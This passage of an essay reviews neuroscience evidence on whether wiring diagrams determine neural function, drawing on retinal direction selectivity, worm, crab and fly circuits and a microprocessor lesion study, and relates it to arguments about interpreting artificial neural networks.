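A small example shows how much depends on the v's. Suppose a dendrite has one input near the cell body and another further out, and a moving object takes 100 milliseconds to travel between them. Each input switches on when the object reaches it and stays on for a fixed time. The dendrite releases transmitter only while both inputs are active.

If the near input lasts 200 milliseconds and the far input lasts 50, an object moving outward activates the near input from 0 to 200 milliseconds and the far input from 100 to 150, so they overlap for 50 milliseconds. An object moving inward activates the far input from 0 to 50 milliseconds and the near input from 100 to 300, so they never overlap. The table gives the results for this and three other pairs of durations.

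| Near input lasts | Far input lasts | Overlap, outward motion | Overlap, inward motion | Preferred direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 50 ms | 50 ms | 0 ms | Outward |
| 50 ms | 200 ms | 0 ms | 50 ms | Inward |
| 50 ms | 50 ms | 0 ms | 0 ms | None |
| 200 ms | 200 ms | 100 ms | 100 ms | None |

All four dendrites have the same two inputs in the same two places. They would look the same in a perfect connectome, even one with every synapse marked as excitatory.

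A difference in delay can also produce the preference for outward motion. If both inputs last 50 milliseconds but the near one starts 100 milliseconds late, they coincide exactly for outward motion and do not overlap for inward motion. The wiring and the dendrite's preference for outward motion are not enough to determine which kind of difference is responsible.

A mechanism of this kind loses much of its selectivity at high speeds. If the object moves four times as fast, the inputs in the first row switch on only 25 milliseconds apart. They still overlap for 50 milliseconds when the motion is outward, but now they also overlap for 25 milliseconds when it is inward.

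### A map of actual synapses

Contact area was a weak point in the evidence for space-time wiring. In *Species-specific wiring for direction selectivity in the mammalian retina* (2016), Ding, Smith and colleagues used a mouse retina with a conventional stain that made the synapses visible. They marked the inputs and outputs of four starburst cells, two ON and two OFF. The marked synapses are much better evidence about each connection than contact area, but they come from far fewer cells.

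Both maps place BC3a inputs well out along the dendrite and show little bipolar input near the tips, although earlier anatomists had expected inputs along the whole length. But Ding and colleagues found that BC1 was also a main source of input to the OFF cells, whereas BC2 and BC3a had stood out in the contact data. They also found BC2 synapses in the zones of both BC1 and BC3a, which would blur the division between near and far inputs that the hypothesis depends on. BC1 and BC3a did occupy separate zones, so a version of the hypothesis could still hold if those two types turned out to have the right timing.

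For ON starburst cells the anatomy was less controversial. Greene, Kim and Seung (2016), in *Analogous Convergence of Sustained and Transient Inputs in Parallel On and Off Pathways*, had used contact area to infer that a type called BC7 connects near the cell body and types in the BC5 group connect further out. Ding and colleagues saw the same order in the synapses. Greene and colleagues thought BC7's responses were probably sustained, largely because of the depth at which its axon ends, though they acknowledged one report to the contrary. Ding and colleagues cited recordings in which BC7's responses were transient, the opposite of what a preference for outward motion would require. The two teams therefore agreed on where the inputs were but could not say whether the arrangement would produce that preference.

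Ding and colleagues suggested that the pattern might not be an adaptation for motion. A starburst dendrite changes depth as it leaves the cell body, and it may connect to whichever bipolar cells end at each depth. Kim and colleagues had considered this for the OFF cells and found that depth was a poor predictor of contact. BC3a, BC3b and BC4 end at the same depths, but BC3a makes much more contact with the starburst cells than the other two.

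The more surprising result was that starburst cells in the mouse inhibit one another near the cell body, on the inner third of the dendrite. Earlier anatomists had found these synapses further out in the rabbit. Ding and colleagues explained the difference by eye size. By their figures, one degree of the visual scene covers about 30 micrometres of a mouse's retina and 150 of a rabbit's. The image of an object crossing the scene at 10 degrees per second therefore moves across the retina at 300 micrometres per second in the mouse and 1,500 in the rabbit. Yet ganglion cells in the two species respond to similar speeds in degrees per second.

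In a simulation of one starburst cell and six neighbours, the team spaced the cells further apart to move the inhibitory synapses outward, as in the rabbit. The simulated dendrite became less selective for motion slower than about 500 micrometres per second. With the mouse arrangement, it stayed selective down to 100 micrometres per second. Calcium imaging then showed that real mouse dendrites are also selective at that speed.

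This is the strongest evidence for the value of wiring in the work on direction selectivity, because a difference that nobody had noticed in recordings led to a prediction about function that an experiment confirmed. The result still depended on physiology. The simulation needed the signs of the synapses and the electrical properties of the dendrites. The team also ran its test only in mice and relied on older recordings for rabbits.

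### What the recordings showed

For several years after 2014, most measurements of the timing of bipolar inputs went against the space-time hypothesis. *Time course of EPSCs in ON-type starburst amacrine cells*, published in *The Journal of Physiology* in 2016, reported that excitatory currents had the same time course near the cell body and far from it. Imaging studies found that most bipolar types of the same polarity responded to small spots with similar timing. Starburst cells also kept their selectivity when experimenters blocked all bipolar input and stimulated the starburst cells directly. However, Fransen and Borghuis (2017) recorded from ON and OFF starburst cells and concluded that the timing of their excitation did vary across the dendrites. But an electrode at the cell body does not show exactly where on the dendrite each input arrives.

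Srivastava, de Rosenroll and colleagues (2022), in *Spatiotemporal properties of glutamate input support direction selectivity in the dendrites*, measured bipolar cell input at the dendrites of ON starburst cells. They made the starburst cells produce a protein that glows when it binds glutamate, the bipolar cells' transmitter, and shone a spot of light on the retina for two seconds. Glutamate rose all along the part of the dendrite that receives bipolar input, but it stayed high for longer near the cell body. On a scale from 0 (purely transient) to 1 (purely sustained), the inputs near the cell body averaged 0.33 and those further out 0.16. The team estimated that near inputs settled at about three packets of transmitter per second and far inputs at about one.

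These measurements support one version of the hypothesis. The near and far inputs differed in duration, as in the first row of the table, but began at about the same time and showed no sign of the lag that Kim and colleagues had cited for the OFF cells. Srivastava and colleagues also found that BC7 gives sustained output, contrary to the recordings that had troubled Ding and colleagues, but they could not put the sensor into BC5 cells. The source of the transient input is therefore still inferred from the anatomy.

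They then carried out the swap from the worked example in a more realistic simulation with 6 near inputs and 12 far ones. The inputs' positions came from the map by Ding and colleagues, and their release rates were estimated from the glutamate recordings. When they exchanged the timings but kept the positions, the dendrite preferred inward motion. When they gave all the inputs the same timing, most of the selectivity disappeared. The reversed preference was weaker than the original, which implies that the simulated dendrite's own properties also favoured outward motion.

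The effect was strongest below 0.5 millimetres per second, as expected from a mechanism with a fixed time difference. Real starburst dendrites are selective from about 0.1 to 2 millimetres per second, so another mechanism must produce most of the selectivity at higher speeds.

The response timing of each cell type also depended on the stimulus. The difference between near and far inputs was clearest with spots larger than 200 micrometres across, and Srivastava and colleagues found no significant difference with rapid random flicker. The effect of spot size probably explains some of the earlier negative results, since one large survey had used spots just big enough to cover a single bipolar cell's receptive field. Because timing varies with the stimulus, adding a single response time for each bipolar cell would not complete a connectome.

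### Selective ganglion cells without selective starburst cells

In the account so far, ganglion cells inherit their direction selectivity from starburst dendrites through asymmetric inhibition. But Hanson, Sethuramanujam and colleagues (2019), in *Retinal direction selectivity in the absence of asymmetric starburst amacrine cell responses*, found that ganglion cells can be direction selective even when starburst dendrites are not.

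They used mice whose starburst cells lacked the receptors through which GABA inhibits them. They also blocked the signals from photoreceptors and bipolar cells with drugs and drove the starburst cells directly, using a light-activated channel. The starburst output stayed clearly selective when they only removed the inhibition or only bypassed the bipolar cells, but the selectivity nearly vanished when they did both. On an index where 0 means equal responses to all directions, the selectivity of the inhibition that starburst cells delivered to ganglion cells fell from 0.33 in normal mice to 0.07.

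The ganglion cells were still selective. They fired for a shorter time, but their preferred direction was the same and their tuning was about as sharp. Hanson and colleagues traced this to a second mechanism that depends on acetylcholine. GABA reaches a ganglion cell mainly from starburst cells on its null side, but acetylcholine reaches it from starburst cells on all sides. An object moving in the preferred direction first activates starburst cells that send acetylcholine and little GABA, so excitation arrives before inhibition. An object moving in the null direction first activates cells that send both, so the inhibition arrives in time to cancel the excitation.

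The direct stimulation was artificial and may not have engaged dendritic channels that matter in normal vision. But the team found the same head start in normal retinas responding to ordinary light. When they blocked the acetylcholine receptors, excitation arrived about 26 milliseconds later and the head start largely disappeared.

This mechanism uses a connection that is scarce in the 2011 map. Briggman and colleagues counted only 41 synapses from the preferred side, yet Chen, Pei and colleagues (2016), in *Stimulus-dependent recruitment of lateral inhibition underlies retinal direction selectivity*, recorded substantial acetylcholine currents from starburst cells on both sides. The usual explanation, which Briggman and colleagues left open, is that acetylcholine diffuses short distances outside the synapses. The synapse count ruled out a large excitatory contribution through preferred-side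 synapses, but the cells on that side could still contribute through diffusion.

Hanson and colleagues point out that if a second mechanism can work alone, ganglion cells should remain selective when acetylcholine is blocked. Over some forty years, many experimenters saw this result and misread it as showing that acetylcholine played no essential part. In Hanson and colleagues' recordings and simulations, the two mechanisms have slightly different effects. The head start produces an early response that is sharply tuned but varies from trial to trial, and the difference in the amount of inhibition produces a later, more reliable one.

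Starburst dendrites become direction selective through several mechanisms, whose importance depends on the stimulus. When Chen and colleagues removed all direct GABA inhibition from starburst cells, ON cells remained as selective as before for a bar moving over a plain background, while OFF cells became less selective. With a noisy background, the ON pathway needed the inhibition too. *Origins of direction selectivity in the primate retina* (Kim, Peterson and colleagues, 2022) reports that macaque starburst cells rely on a strong suppressive surround that arrives through bipolar cells and does not use GABA. A later model, *Two mechanisms for direction selectivity in a model of the primate starburst amacrine cell*, compares the wiring in macaques and mice. Bipolar inputs run the whole length of the dendrite in the macaque and stop two-thirds of the way along in the mouse, but simulated cells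 of the two species were about equally selective. Different wiring can therefore support the same preference, just as the same wiring can support opposite preferences in the worked example.

### Which steps an artificial network would need

The strong form of premise 2 fails for this circuit because, after the work done since 2011, the function of the starburst synapses is no longer largely unknown. The weaker form, that wiring alone was not enough, holds at every stage. Researchers used wiring to propose mechanisms and exclude some of them, but they needed measurements of timing to choose among the rest. They kept several because the retina uses more than one.

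Some of this work would be unnecessary in an artificial network whose timing is fully specified. Suppose that a unit in such a network receives video in frames of 50 milliseconds. N is 1 in any frame where the object is at the near position, F is 1 where it is at the far position, and the unit fires in frame t when

Nₜ + Nₜ₋₁ + Nₜ₋₂ + Nₜ₋₃ + Fₜ > 1.5

This is the first row of the table. The near input counts for four frames, or 200 milliseconds, and the far input for one. An object moving outward is at the near position in frame 0 and at the far position in frame 2, when the sum reaches 2 and the unit fires. An object moving inward never brings the sum above 1. Swapping the durations would mean attaching the three extra weights to past values of F instead of N. The weights therefore show how long each input counts, and a reader of the file could work out the preferred direction without running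 the network. In the retina, the eight years of argument from the contact map of 2014 to the glutamate recordings of 2022 were mostly about numbers that this file would contain.

Briggman and colleagues recorded cells' responses before tracing their wiring. An artificial network wouldn't require that step, because one could calculate each unit's preferred direction from the weights, though showing the network some moving bars would usually be quicker.

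Other steps would still be necessary even if every weight and delay were known. Someone had to think of comparing near inputs with far ones before the contact areas meant anything, and a researcher with a list of exact weights would still have to think of that comparison. Experiments like Hanson's and Chen's would also still be needed, since a network can contain two mechanisms for the same result as easily as a retina can. A researcher who deleted one of them and saw no change in the output could make the same mistake about it that physiologists made about acetylcholine.

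## Whether signs, strengths and dynamics would close the gap

In replying to the retina argument, Olah assumes that wiring diagrams fail because they leave out the signs and strengths of connections and the dynamics of the cells, meaning how each cell's activity changes over time. If so, adding this information to a complete diagram should make it a good guide to activity. Researchers can't test this in the retina, because none of its maps is complete. They can test it in small invertebrates, and have approached the question in three ways. They have watched one circuit behave differently under different conditions, compared a whole wiring diagram with measured signals, and tried to fill in the missing information in a computer model.

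### One diagram, several circuits

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have found a role in behaviour for more than 60% of its neuron types, but they know much less about the connections. A worm speeds up when its tail is touched, and researchers worked out which neurons this requires by killing them with a laser. PLM, the touch-sensing neuron in the tail, makes 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron. Only one of those classes is essential for the response, and PLM connects to it through two gap junctions and two chemical synapses. For touch to the head, the key link is two synapses out of 58. Synapse counts were a poor guide to which connections mattered, and early guesses about how signals flow through the wiring diagram were largely wrong.

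Strengths would have helped there, but one list of strengths can't resolve the ambiguity in some parts of the diagram. For example, the sensory neuron ADL detects a pheromone. Its chemical synapses drive the worm away from the pheromone, while its gap junctions promote gathering with other worms. The diagram includes both sets of connections, and which has the greater effect depends on conditions.

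Many of those conditions are chemical. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, serotonin and small proteins called neuropeptides, can spread well beyond the synapse and change how neurons behave for seconds, minutes or hours. In the worm's gathering circuit, a neuropeptide receptor can effectively silence the gap-junction route while leaving the chemical synapses working.

The best-studied case is a cluster of about 27 neurons that moves a crab's stomach. It produces two rhythms, a continuous one called pyloric and an occasional one called gastric, and many of its neurons can switch between them. Neuromodulators can affect every neuron and synapse in the cluster, and some synapses are silent until the right neuromodulator arrives. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of modulation as a selection from "a menu of possible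 latent circuits".

A circuit of two cells is enough to show the effect. Experimenters took two neurons from the crab's cluster that do not normally connect and used a computer to create artificial inhibitory synapses between them, which made the neurons fire in alternation. The wiring diagram stayed the same, with each neuron inhibiting the other, but the experimenters could greatly change the period of the rhythm by adjusting the strength of the synapses or one of the currents through the neurons' own membranes.

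The retina has modulators too. Some amacrine cells release dopamine around dawn, which helps switch the retina from night vision to day vision. The coupling between photoreceptors weakens, so the retina resolves finer detail but becomes less sensitive to light.

Rivlin-Etzion, Wei and Feller (2012), in *Visual stimulation reverses the directional preference of direction-selective retinal ganglion cells*, found that drifting stripes alone could turn a direction-selective cell's preferred direction by 180 degrees. In the example on the Weizmann Institute's page *Using reversal in DSGCs to shed new light on the mechanisms*, 40 seconds of moving stripes were enough. The reversal was long-lasting and occurred in both young and adult mice.

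After those 40 seconds, the asymmetric starburst synapses that Briggman and colleagues counted would still predict the cell's original preference, and would therefore be a wrong guide to its current one. Rivlin-Etzion and colleagues attribute the change to dynamic mechanisms within fixed wiring. One candidate is a change in the balance between a cell's centre, the patch of the image that drives it most directly, and its surround, the area around that patch, which has the opposite effect. The Weizmann Institute's *Dynamic Computations in the Retina* reports that such changes can underlie the reversals. It also lists a 2014 paper by Vlasits and colleagues, whose title states that visual stimulation switches the polarity (ON or OFF) of the excitatory input to starburst cells.

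Even a connectome that recorded the sign, strength and delay of every synapse would describe the circuit in only one state. To predict its behaviour in other states, a scientist would also need to know how these values change and the current value of whatever controls them. The gap is still one of missing data, but closing it would take much more than one number per connection.

### Different parameters, the same rhythm

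The crab's stomach also provides evidence in the other direction. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the pyloric circuit, each with a different combination of synapse strengths and neuron properties. They found that widely different combinations could produce nearly indistinguishable activity.

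Later models have repeated the result. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes simulated circuits whose rhythms matched in the order and relative timing of the cells' bursts, but seven of the 15 parameters varied over more than 94% of the range the search allowed. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* reports the same for a model of part of the hippocampus that makes similar inputs easier to tell apart. The 47 networks that could do this had widely varying synaptic weights, and in one, a whole class of neurons never fired.

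A chain of three neurons shows how this can happen. Suppose A drives B with strength a, B drives C with strength b, and each neuron passes on its input multiplied by the strength of the connection. C's response to A is then a × b. If a and b are 1 and 4 in one animal and 4 and 1 in another, the response is 4 in both, and an experimenter who only stimulates A and records C can't tell the animals apart. If the experimenter stimulates B instead, C's response is 4 in the first animal and 1 in the second. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* makes this point about real circuits, where disturbing the activity can expose differences that don't appear in normal output.

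The chain also shows a danger of combining data from several animals, as retinal researchers usually must. The average strength of each connection across these two animals is 2.5, and a circuit built from the averages would have a response of 6.25, which neither animal has.

In the 2004 result, as with the unit that computes AND under two sets of weights, the settings determine the output (from a given starting state) but cannot be inferred from it. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to work out a brain's missing parameters from its behaviour. It is not a reason to doubt that knowing the parameters would help, though people sometimes cite it as one, and it is no objection to Olah, whose researcher reads the weights directly.

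*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a more recent study, extends the 2004 model. It starts from 100 versions with different parameters and similar output, and its main finding is that the rhythm tolerates changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons' own electrical properties. If that is true of other circuits, connectomes provide more information about the parameters that matter less. Synapse counts and contact areas give some indication of a connection's strength, but almost none of the currents in a cell's membrane.

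### The worm's wiring and its measured signals

Randi and colleagues tested a worm's whole wiring diagram against neural activity. They engineered worms so that a pulse of light could activate one chosen neuron while a microscope recorded calcium in the others. They activated a neuron every 30 seconds in 113 worms, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical standard, 1,310 of these pairs (6%) had a functional connection, meaning that activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, whether directly or through neurons in between.

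To compare this with the anatomy, the team simulated the same experiment. They took connection strengths from the connectome, estimated signs from gene expression, and made common assumptions about timing. Pairs of neurons with a larger predicted response tended to have a larger measured one, and directly connected neurons were more likely to affect each other than neurons several steps apart. But the overall match was poor. On the usual scale, where 1 is perfect agreement, the score was below 0, so the predictions did worse than assigning every pair the average response.

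Randi and colleagues then came close to testing Olah's assumption directly. They fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, allowing only connections in the wiring diagram. The agreement improved but was still poor.

One reason is that some signals don't travel along the wiring. Neurons can release neuropeptides that diffuse through the surrounding fluid to cells with the right receptors. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded when the team activated it. Three types responded strongly even though, based on the anatomy, they should not have. Their responses were weaker or absent in mutant worms that lack a protein needed for this kind of release. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that appear to communicate only in this way, some of them in less than a second. Adjusting the strengths of the known synapses cannot represent these signals,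 because the wiring diagram has no connections for them.

These signals are probably not the whole explanation, since the anatomical predictions were somewhat better for the mutants but still poor. The simulation may also explain some of the mismatch. It relied on assumptions about timescales and about how neurons respond, and a wrong equation will fit badly however well its parameters are chosen. The worms were also unusual. They carried so many added genes that they moved at less than a fifth of the normal speed when free, and the team immobilised them for the recordings. Still, many pairs of neurons with a direct synaptic connection showed no functional connection, and that discrepancy does not depend on any simulation.

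More recent work on the worm has had mixed results. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) groups neurons by how they synchronise in a model built on the connectome. The groups differ from those in the measured atlas, though the model and the atlas don't cover exactly the same neurons, and the model leaves out signals that travel outside synapses. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (December 2025) covers only the neurons that control forward and backward movement. Without stimulation, the simulated forward neurons settled at a higher level than the reversal neurons, in line with earlier evidence that the worm's network is biased towards forward movement. Modelling a small circuit with a known function may be a more realistic goal than modelling the whole head.

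### Training the fly's missing numbers

The most successful restoration so far is of a circuit of that kind. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the motion-detecting part of the fruit fly's optic lobe, which they call the equivalent of the mammalian retina. The fly has its own direction-selective cells, T4 for bright edges and T5 for dark ones. Each has four subtypes, which respond most strongly to motion up, down, forwards or backwards.

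The team used no recordings of neural activity to build the model. They proceeded as follows:

1. They combined partial maps of the optic lobe into one average circuit of 64 cell types and repeated it across 721 columns, each corresponding to one facet of the eye. This made a network of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.
2. They took the sign of each connection from data on which transmitters and receptors the cell types produce.
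3. They gave every neuron the same simple equation, and required all neurons of one type to share the same parameters. This left 734 unknown numbers.
4. They fed video into the model's photoreceptors and trained the unknown numbers so that a second, smaller network could read the direction and speed of motion at each point from the model's activity. The second network saw only one instant at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself.
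5. They repeated the training to obtain 50 models, and compared the activity of the simulated cells with published recordings from 26 studies.

In simplified notation, the equation for the voltage V of neuron i is

τᵢ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + rᵢ + Σⱼ sᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ nᵢⱼ max(Vⱼ, 0) + eᵢ

Here eᵢ is the light input, which only photoreceptors receive, and the sum is over all neurons j that connect to neuron i. The connectome provides nᵢⱼ, the number of synapses, and gene expression provides the sign sᵢⱼ. Training has to find the time constant τᵢ (which determines how fast the neuron reacts), the resting voltage rᵢ, and the strength αᵢⱼ of a single synapse between the cell types of neurons j and i. The term max(Vⱼ, 0) means that a neuron releases transmitter only when its voltage is above a threshold.

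The models agreed well with experiments. Other laboratories had established whether 32 of the cell types respond to light turning on or off. The median of the ten best models was right for all 32, and the best single model was right for 30. The models also made T4 selective for moving bright edges and T5 for moving dark ones, and correctly made the cells that feed them unselective. They made some errors, such as giving a cell type called Tm4 the wrong response to brief flashes.

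The paper's abstract attributes this to measurements "of only the connectivity", but the model also relied on signs taken from gene expression and a task chosen by the researchers. They could choose motion detection because decades of experiments had shown that this circuit detects motion. They would have no task to train the model on if nobody knew the circuit's role.

Lappalainen and colleagues measured each ingredient's contribution by removing it. With full wiring and signs but random values for the 734 numbers, the models still predicted which cells respond to light and which to dark, but failed to predict direction selectivity. When the team trained the synapse counts instead of taking them from the connectome, the models could predict which cells are direction selective but not which direction they prefer. Models given only which cell types connect, and not which individual cells,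 predicted poorly even after training. Without the signs, the models could not accurately predict which cells respond to light and which to dark.

All 50 trained models had the same wiring, synapse counts, signs and task, but they differed in the tuning of T4c, the subtype that prefers upward motion in real flies. T4c preferred upward motion in one group of models (average error on the training task 5.297), downward motion in another (5.316), and had no preference in a third (5.357). The upward group's error was the lowest, but it was less than half a percent below the downward group's. Across all the models, lower error went with more realistic tuning, with a correlation of only 0.60.

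The upward and downward groups differed in two of the cell types that inhibit T4, Mi4 and Mi9. In models with the correct direction, Mi4 responded to light and Mi9 to dark, as in the fly. In models with the opposite direction, these responses were reversed, much as swapping the starburst dendrite's fast and slow inputs reverses its preferred direction. A single recording of T4c's preferred direction therefore lets an experimenter discard every model in the wrong groups, and the remaining models also have the correct Mi4 and Mi9 responses.

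Since then, Nern, Loesche and colleagues have mapped an entire optic lobe, with about 53,000 neurons in 732 types (*Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*, 2025). Future models can therefore start from much better wiring data than that for the 64 types, which was assembled from partial maps. Nern and colleagues also credit one of the earlier maps with starting a decade of experiments on T4 and T5, because it showed which cells contact them and where. That map may therefore have prompted some of the recordings that confirmed the 2024 model.

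### Sparse wiring and a few recordings

The fly model might have worked because fly neurons connect to few of their possible partners. Each absent connection leaves one less strength to determine, so sparse wiring should leave fewer ways to perform the task. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this on artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. They built 25 networks at each level of sparseness and hid some of the parameters. For each network, they trained a copy with the same wiring on the same task, then compared the activity of matching units in the original and the copy.

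Copies given only the wiring, meaning which units connect, had a typical correlation with the original of 0.85 for networks with 10% of the possible connections and 0.38 for networks with 80%. Adding a noisy estimate of each connection's strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density. Wiring alone was therefore a good guide only in sparse networks. Since most artificial networks are dense, the value of reading their weights lies in the connection strengths rather than the wiring diagram.

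Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, asked what happens when the connections are known but the properties of the neurons are not. They used an artificial "teacher" network to stand in for a brain. A "student" network received the teacher's connectome but not its single-neuron parameters, such as each unit's gain (how steeply it responds to input) and bias (a constant added to its input). They trained the student to match the activity of a sample of the teacher's units and checked whether it also predicted the activity of the rest. Two of the teachers used real wiring, one from the circuit that controls movement in fly larvae and the other from the circuit that tracks heading in adult flies.

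Recording a small number of units was enough for the student to predict the others well above chance. The minimum number depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not the size of the network. Dimensionality is the number of independent patterns needed to describe what all the units do together. If the activity of each of a thousand neurons is a different mixture of the same three patterns, the dimensionality is three. The theory also estimates which neurons an experimenter should record first.

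Without the connectome, the student failed to predict the unrecorded units. This is the best argument for wiring diagrams in the debate, because it shows that a map can make a few recordings far more informative even when it can't determine activity by itself. However, the teachers were simulations, and the students were given the teachers' exact connections. A retinal map gives only rough estimates of connection strength, and a real circuit may have modulators or diffusing signals that neither network includes. Its activity also may not be low-dimensional, particularly when the retina is responding to natural scenes.

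### How much of the gap is missing parameters

In the fly's motion circuit, most of the gap came from missing parameters. Models given the wiring, the signs, a known task and 734 fitted numbers reproduced most of what physiologists had measured, and one recording could settle the largest remaining disagreement among them. In the worm, fitted signs and strengths did not close the gap, partly because some signals are absent from the wiring diagram. In the crab and the retina, the parameters themselves change with the animal's chemistry or with what it has just seen. Connectomes therefore lack more than parameters, but everything they lack is information, and the function is underdetermined until someone supplies it. An artificial network's file and code contain the equivalent of all this information, including any rule by which the effective connections change. On this point, the evidence supports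 a stronger version of Olah's reply than the one he gave.

But someone can predict activity without being able to describe the procedure that produces it. Lappalainen and colleagues could read every weight and voltage in their trained models, but they still had to analyse them to learn why T4c prefers upward motion. They separated the currents that reach the cell from each of its inputs and compared them for upward and downward motion. They found fast excitation together with delayed inhibition from a slightly different position, and traced most of the difference between directions to the timing of the inhibition from Mi4. They also found that T4 cells with the same preference excite one another, a contribution that earlier research had largely overlooked. A reader can follow and check this account without running the model.

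For other cells, the models' predictions have no explanation this simple. Cells need lopsided input from several columns to detect the direction of motion, and the team estimated that 19 cell types have it. Only 12 of these were direction selective in the models. Selectivity did not correlate strongly with the distance between a cell's excitatory and inhibitory inputs, an obvious candidate for the cause. The team suggests that selectivity depends on connections across the whole network, which may well be true but does not explain how the 12 differ from the other seven.

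A fitted network can also have the wrong mechanism, as the model of the missing-flash response apparently did. In other teacher-student simulations, a student fitted to only some of the teacher's units worked differently from the teacher, even though their architectures matched. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* addresses the same problem in networks fitted to recordings from the cortex. It tests whether a network can also predict what happens when experimenters use light to switch neurons on or off, which is harder to get right by accident.

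Researchers can also propose a procedure without first predicting all the activity. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, examined the wiring of the fly's optic lobe and proposed that six little-known cell types serve form vision. The cells would signal the orientation of whatever is in front of one small part of the eye, and neurons further on would combine those signals into more complex shapes. The proposal may be wrong, and Seung offers it for experimenters to test, but unlike 734 fitted numbers, it is already in terms that a person can use.

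## What recording every activation adds

Olah's list of advantages in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* covers activity as well as weights, and mentions that researchers often record every unit in a network on millions of natural stimuli. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, describes trained networks as fully observable and fully open to intervention. For activity, full observability means that a researcher can record every unit at once, on any input, and get the same numbers each time, which experimenters cannot do even with *C. elegans*.

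In an artificial network, the weights and the input together determine every activation, so recording the activations adds no new information. Recordings can only help explain a function that the weights already determine. In the retina, recordings help explain the function and also supply facts missing from the wiring map, such as the timing of bipolar cells.

### How much of a retina physiologists can record

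Experimenters can observe the retina more fully than most nervous tissue, because they control its input and can record its output. In 2016, Baden, Berens and colleagues reported calcium recordings from more than 11,000 cells, which they sorted by response into more than 30 output channels. Gonschorek, Oesterle and colleagues added another large collection in *A large-scale dataset of functional mouse ganglion cell layer responses* (2026).

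Interneurons, the cells between the photoreceptors and the ganglion cells, are much harder to record. In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) had recordings from 43 salamander interneurons (7 bipolar cells, 26 amacrine cells and 10 that could have been either). They made these recordings with fine electrodes inside the cells, in different retinas from those that supplied their ganglion cell data. Because of noise, they kept only ganglion cells whose average response to a stimulus was reasonably consistent from one block of repeats to another, which left 26 cells from three retinas.

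Researchers seldom record neural activity and map wiring in the same tissue. In 1979 Francis Crick cited "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue", together with the firing of all its neurons, as an example of an impossible request. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* now comes close to providing both for one such cube, though its recordings cover only excitatory neurons.

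Bae, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Museum of Retinal Ganglion Cells with Dense Anatomy and Physiology*, paired anatomy with physiology for the ganglion cells in the patch of mouse retina where Briggman and colleagues had counted starburst synapses. The patch is about a third of a millimetre across. Almost 30,000 players of EyeWire helped reconstruct 396 ganglion cells, and the team extracted calcium signals for 326 of them. An online "museum" displays each cell's shape beside its responses.

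Bae and colleagues sorted 381 of the cells into 47 groups by anatomy alone, mostly by the depth of their branches, and then compared the groups' responses. This let them test an old rule that ganglion cells give sustained responses if they branch near either edge of the inner plexiform layer and transient ones if they branch in the middle. To measure how sustained each cell's response was, the team divided its response 0.8 seconds after the stimulus was due by its peak up to then. Only the cells that branch along the inner edge, next to the ganglion cell bodies, were significantly more sustained than the rest. Bipolar cells that end there are also the most sustained of their class, so the ganglion cells may inherit the property from them.

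The pairing therefore corrected a rule and suggested a cause, but it did not show how any of the 47 groups computes its response. The museum has no recordings from the bipolar and amacrine cells, which do most of that computation, and its only stimulus is a bright bar moving in eight directions. Since a bar takes longer to cross a large cell's receptive field, large cells' responses could look sustained merely because of the cells' size. The team corrected for this and found much the same pattern, but nobody can check the correction by flashing a spot at the same cells, because the tissue was already dead when the electron microscopy began.

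### A chip with every state known

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, asked what neuroscientists' methods would reveal if none of these limits applied. Enthusiasts had traced the 3,510 main transistors of the 6502 chip from microscope photographs, which led to a simulator that gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording used it to run ten seconds of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour.

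Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* calls the experiments "rigged" because the researchers already knew how the chip works. That knowledge also made the experiments a test of the methods. A processor repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the numbers in two registers (small storage locations inside the chip). The addition is done by adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A successful method would have recovered at least part of this hierarchy.

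In their lesion analysis, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Nearly half of the lesions made no difference, and 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 186 stopped only one game, which a naive reader might take as evidence that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

A fault can stop only one game even when the faulty part has nothing to do with that game. Suppose a fault in an adder prevents the chip from carrying a one from the fourth binary digit to the fifth. The chip still adds 3 and 4 correctly, because that sum needs no carry, but it gets 1 instead of 17 for 9 plus 8. If Donkey Kong is the only game that needs this carry while starting up, only Donkey Kong fails. Researchers who tested a different set of games could give the same part a different label.

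The tuning analysis treated each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse and plotted each transistor's switching rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors showed strong tuning, much like neurons that respond best to a certain brightness. Jonas and Kording knew that the five they displayed had no direct role in setting brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the chip's activity and the screen differ between stages of a game.

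They also looked for correlations in a sample of 64 transistors. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that assumed the transistors act independently was very bad at predicting how many would switch together. Neuroscientists find the same combination in living tissue and often hope to use it to learn how neurons interact. In the chip, it arose from simple interactions between identical parts, and the statistics did not reveal what those interactions compute.

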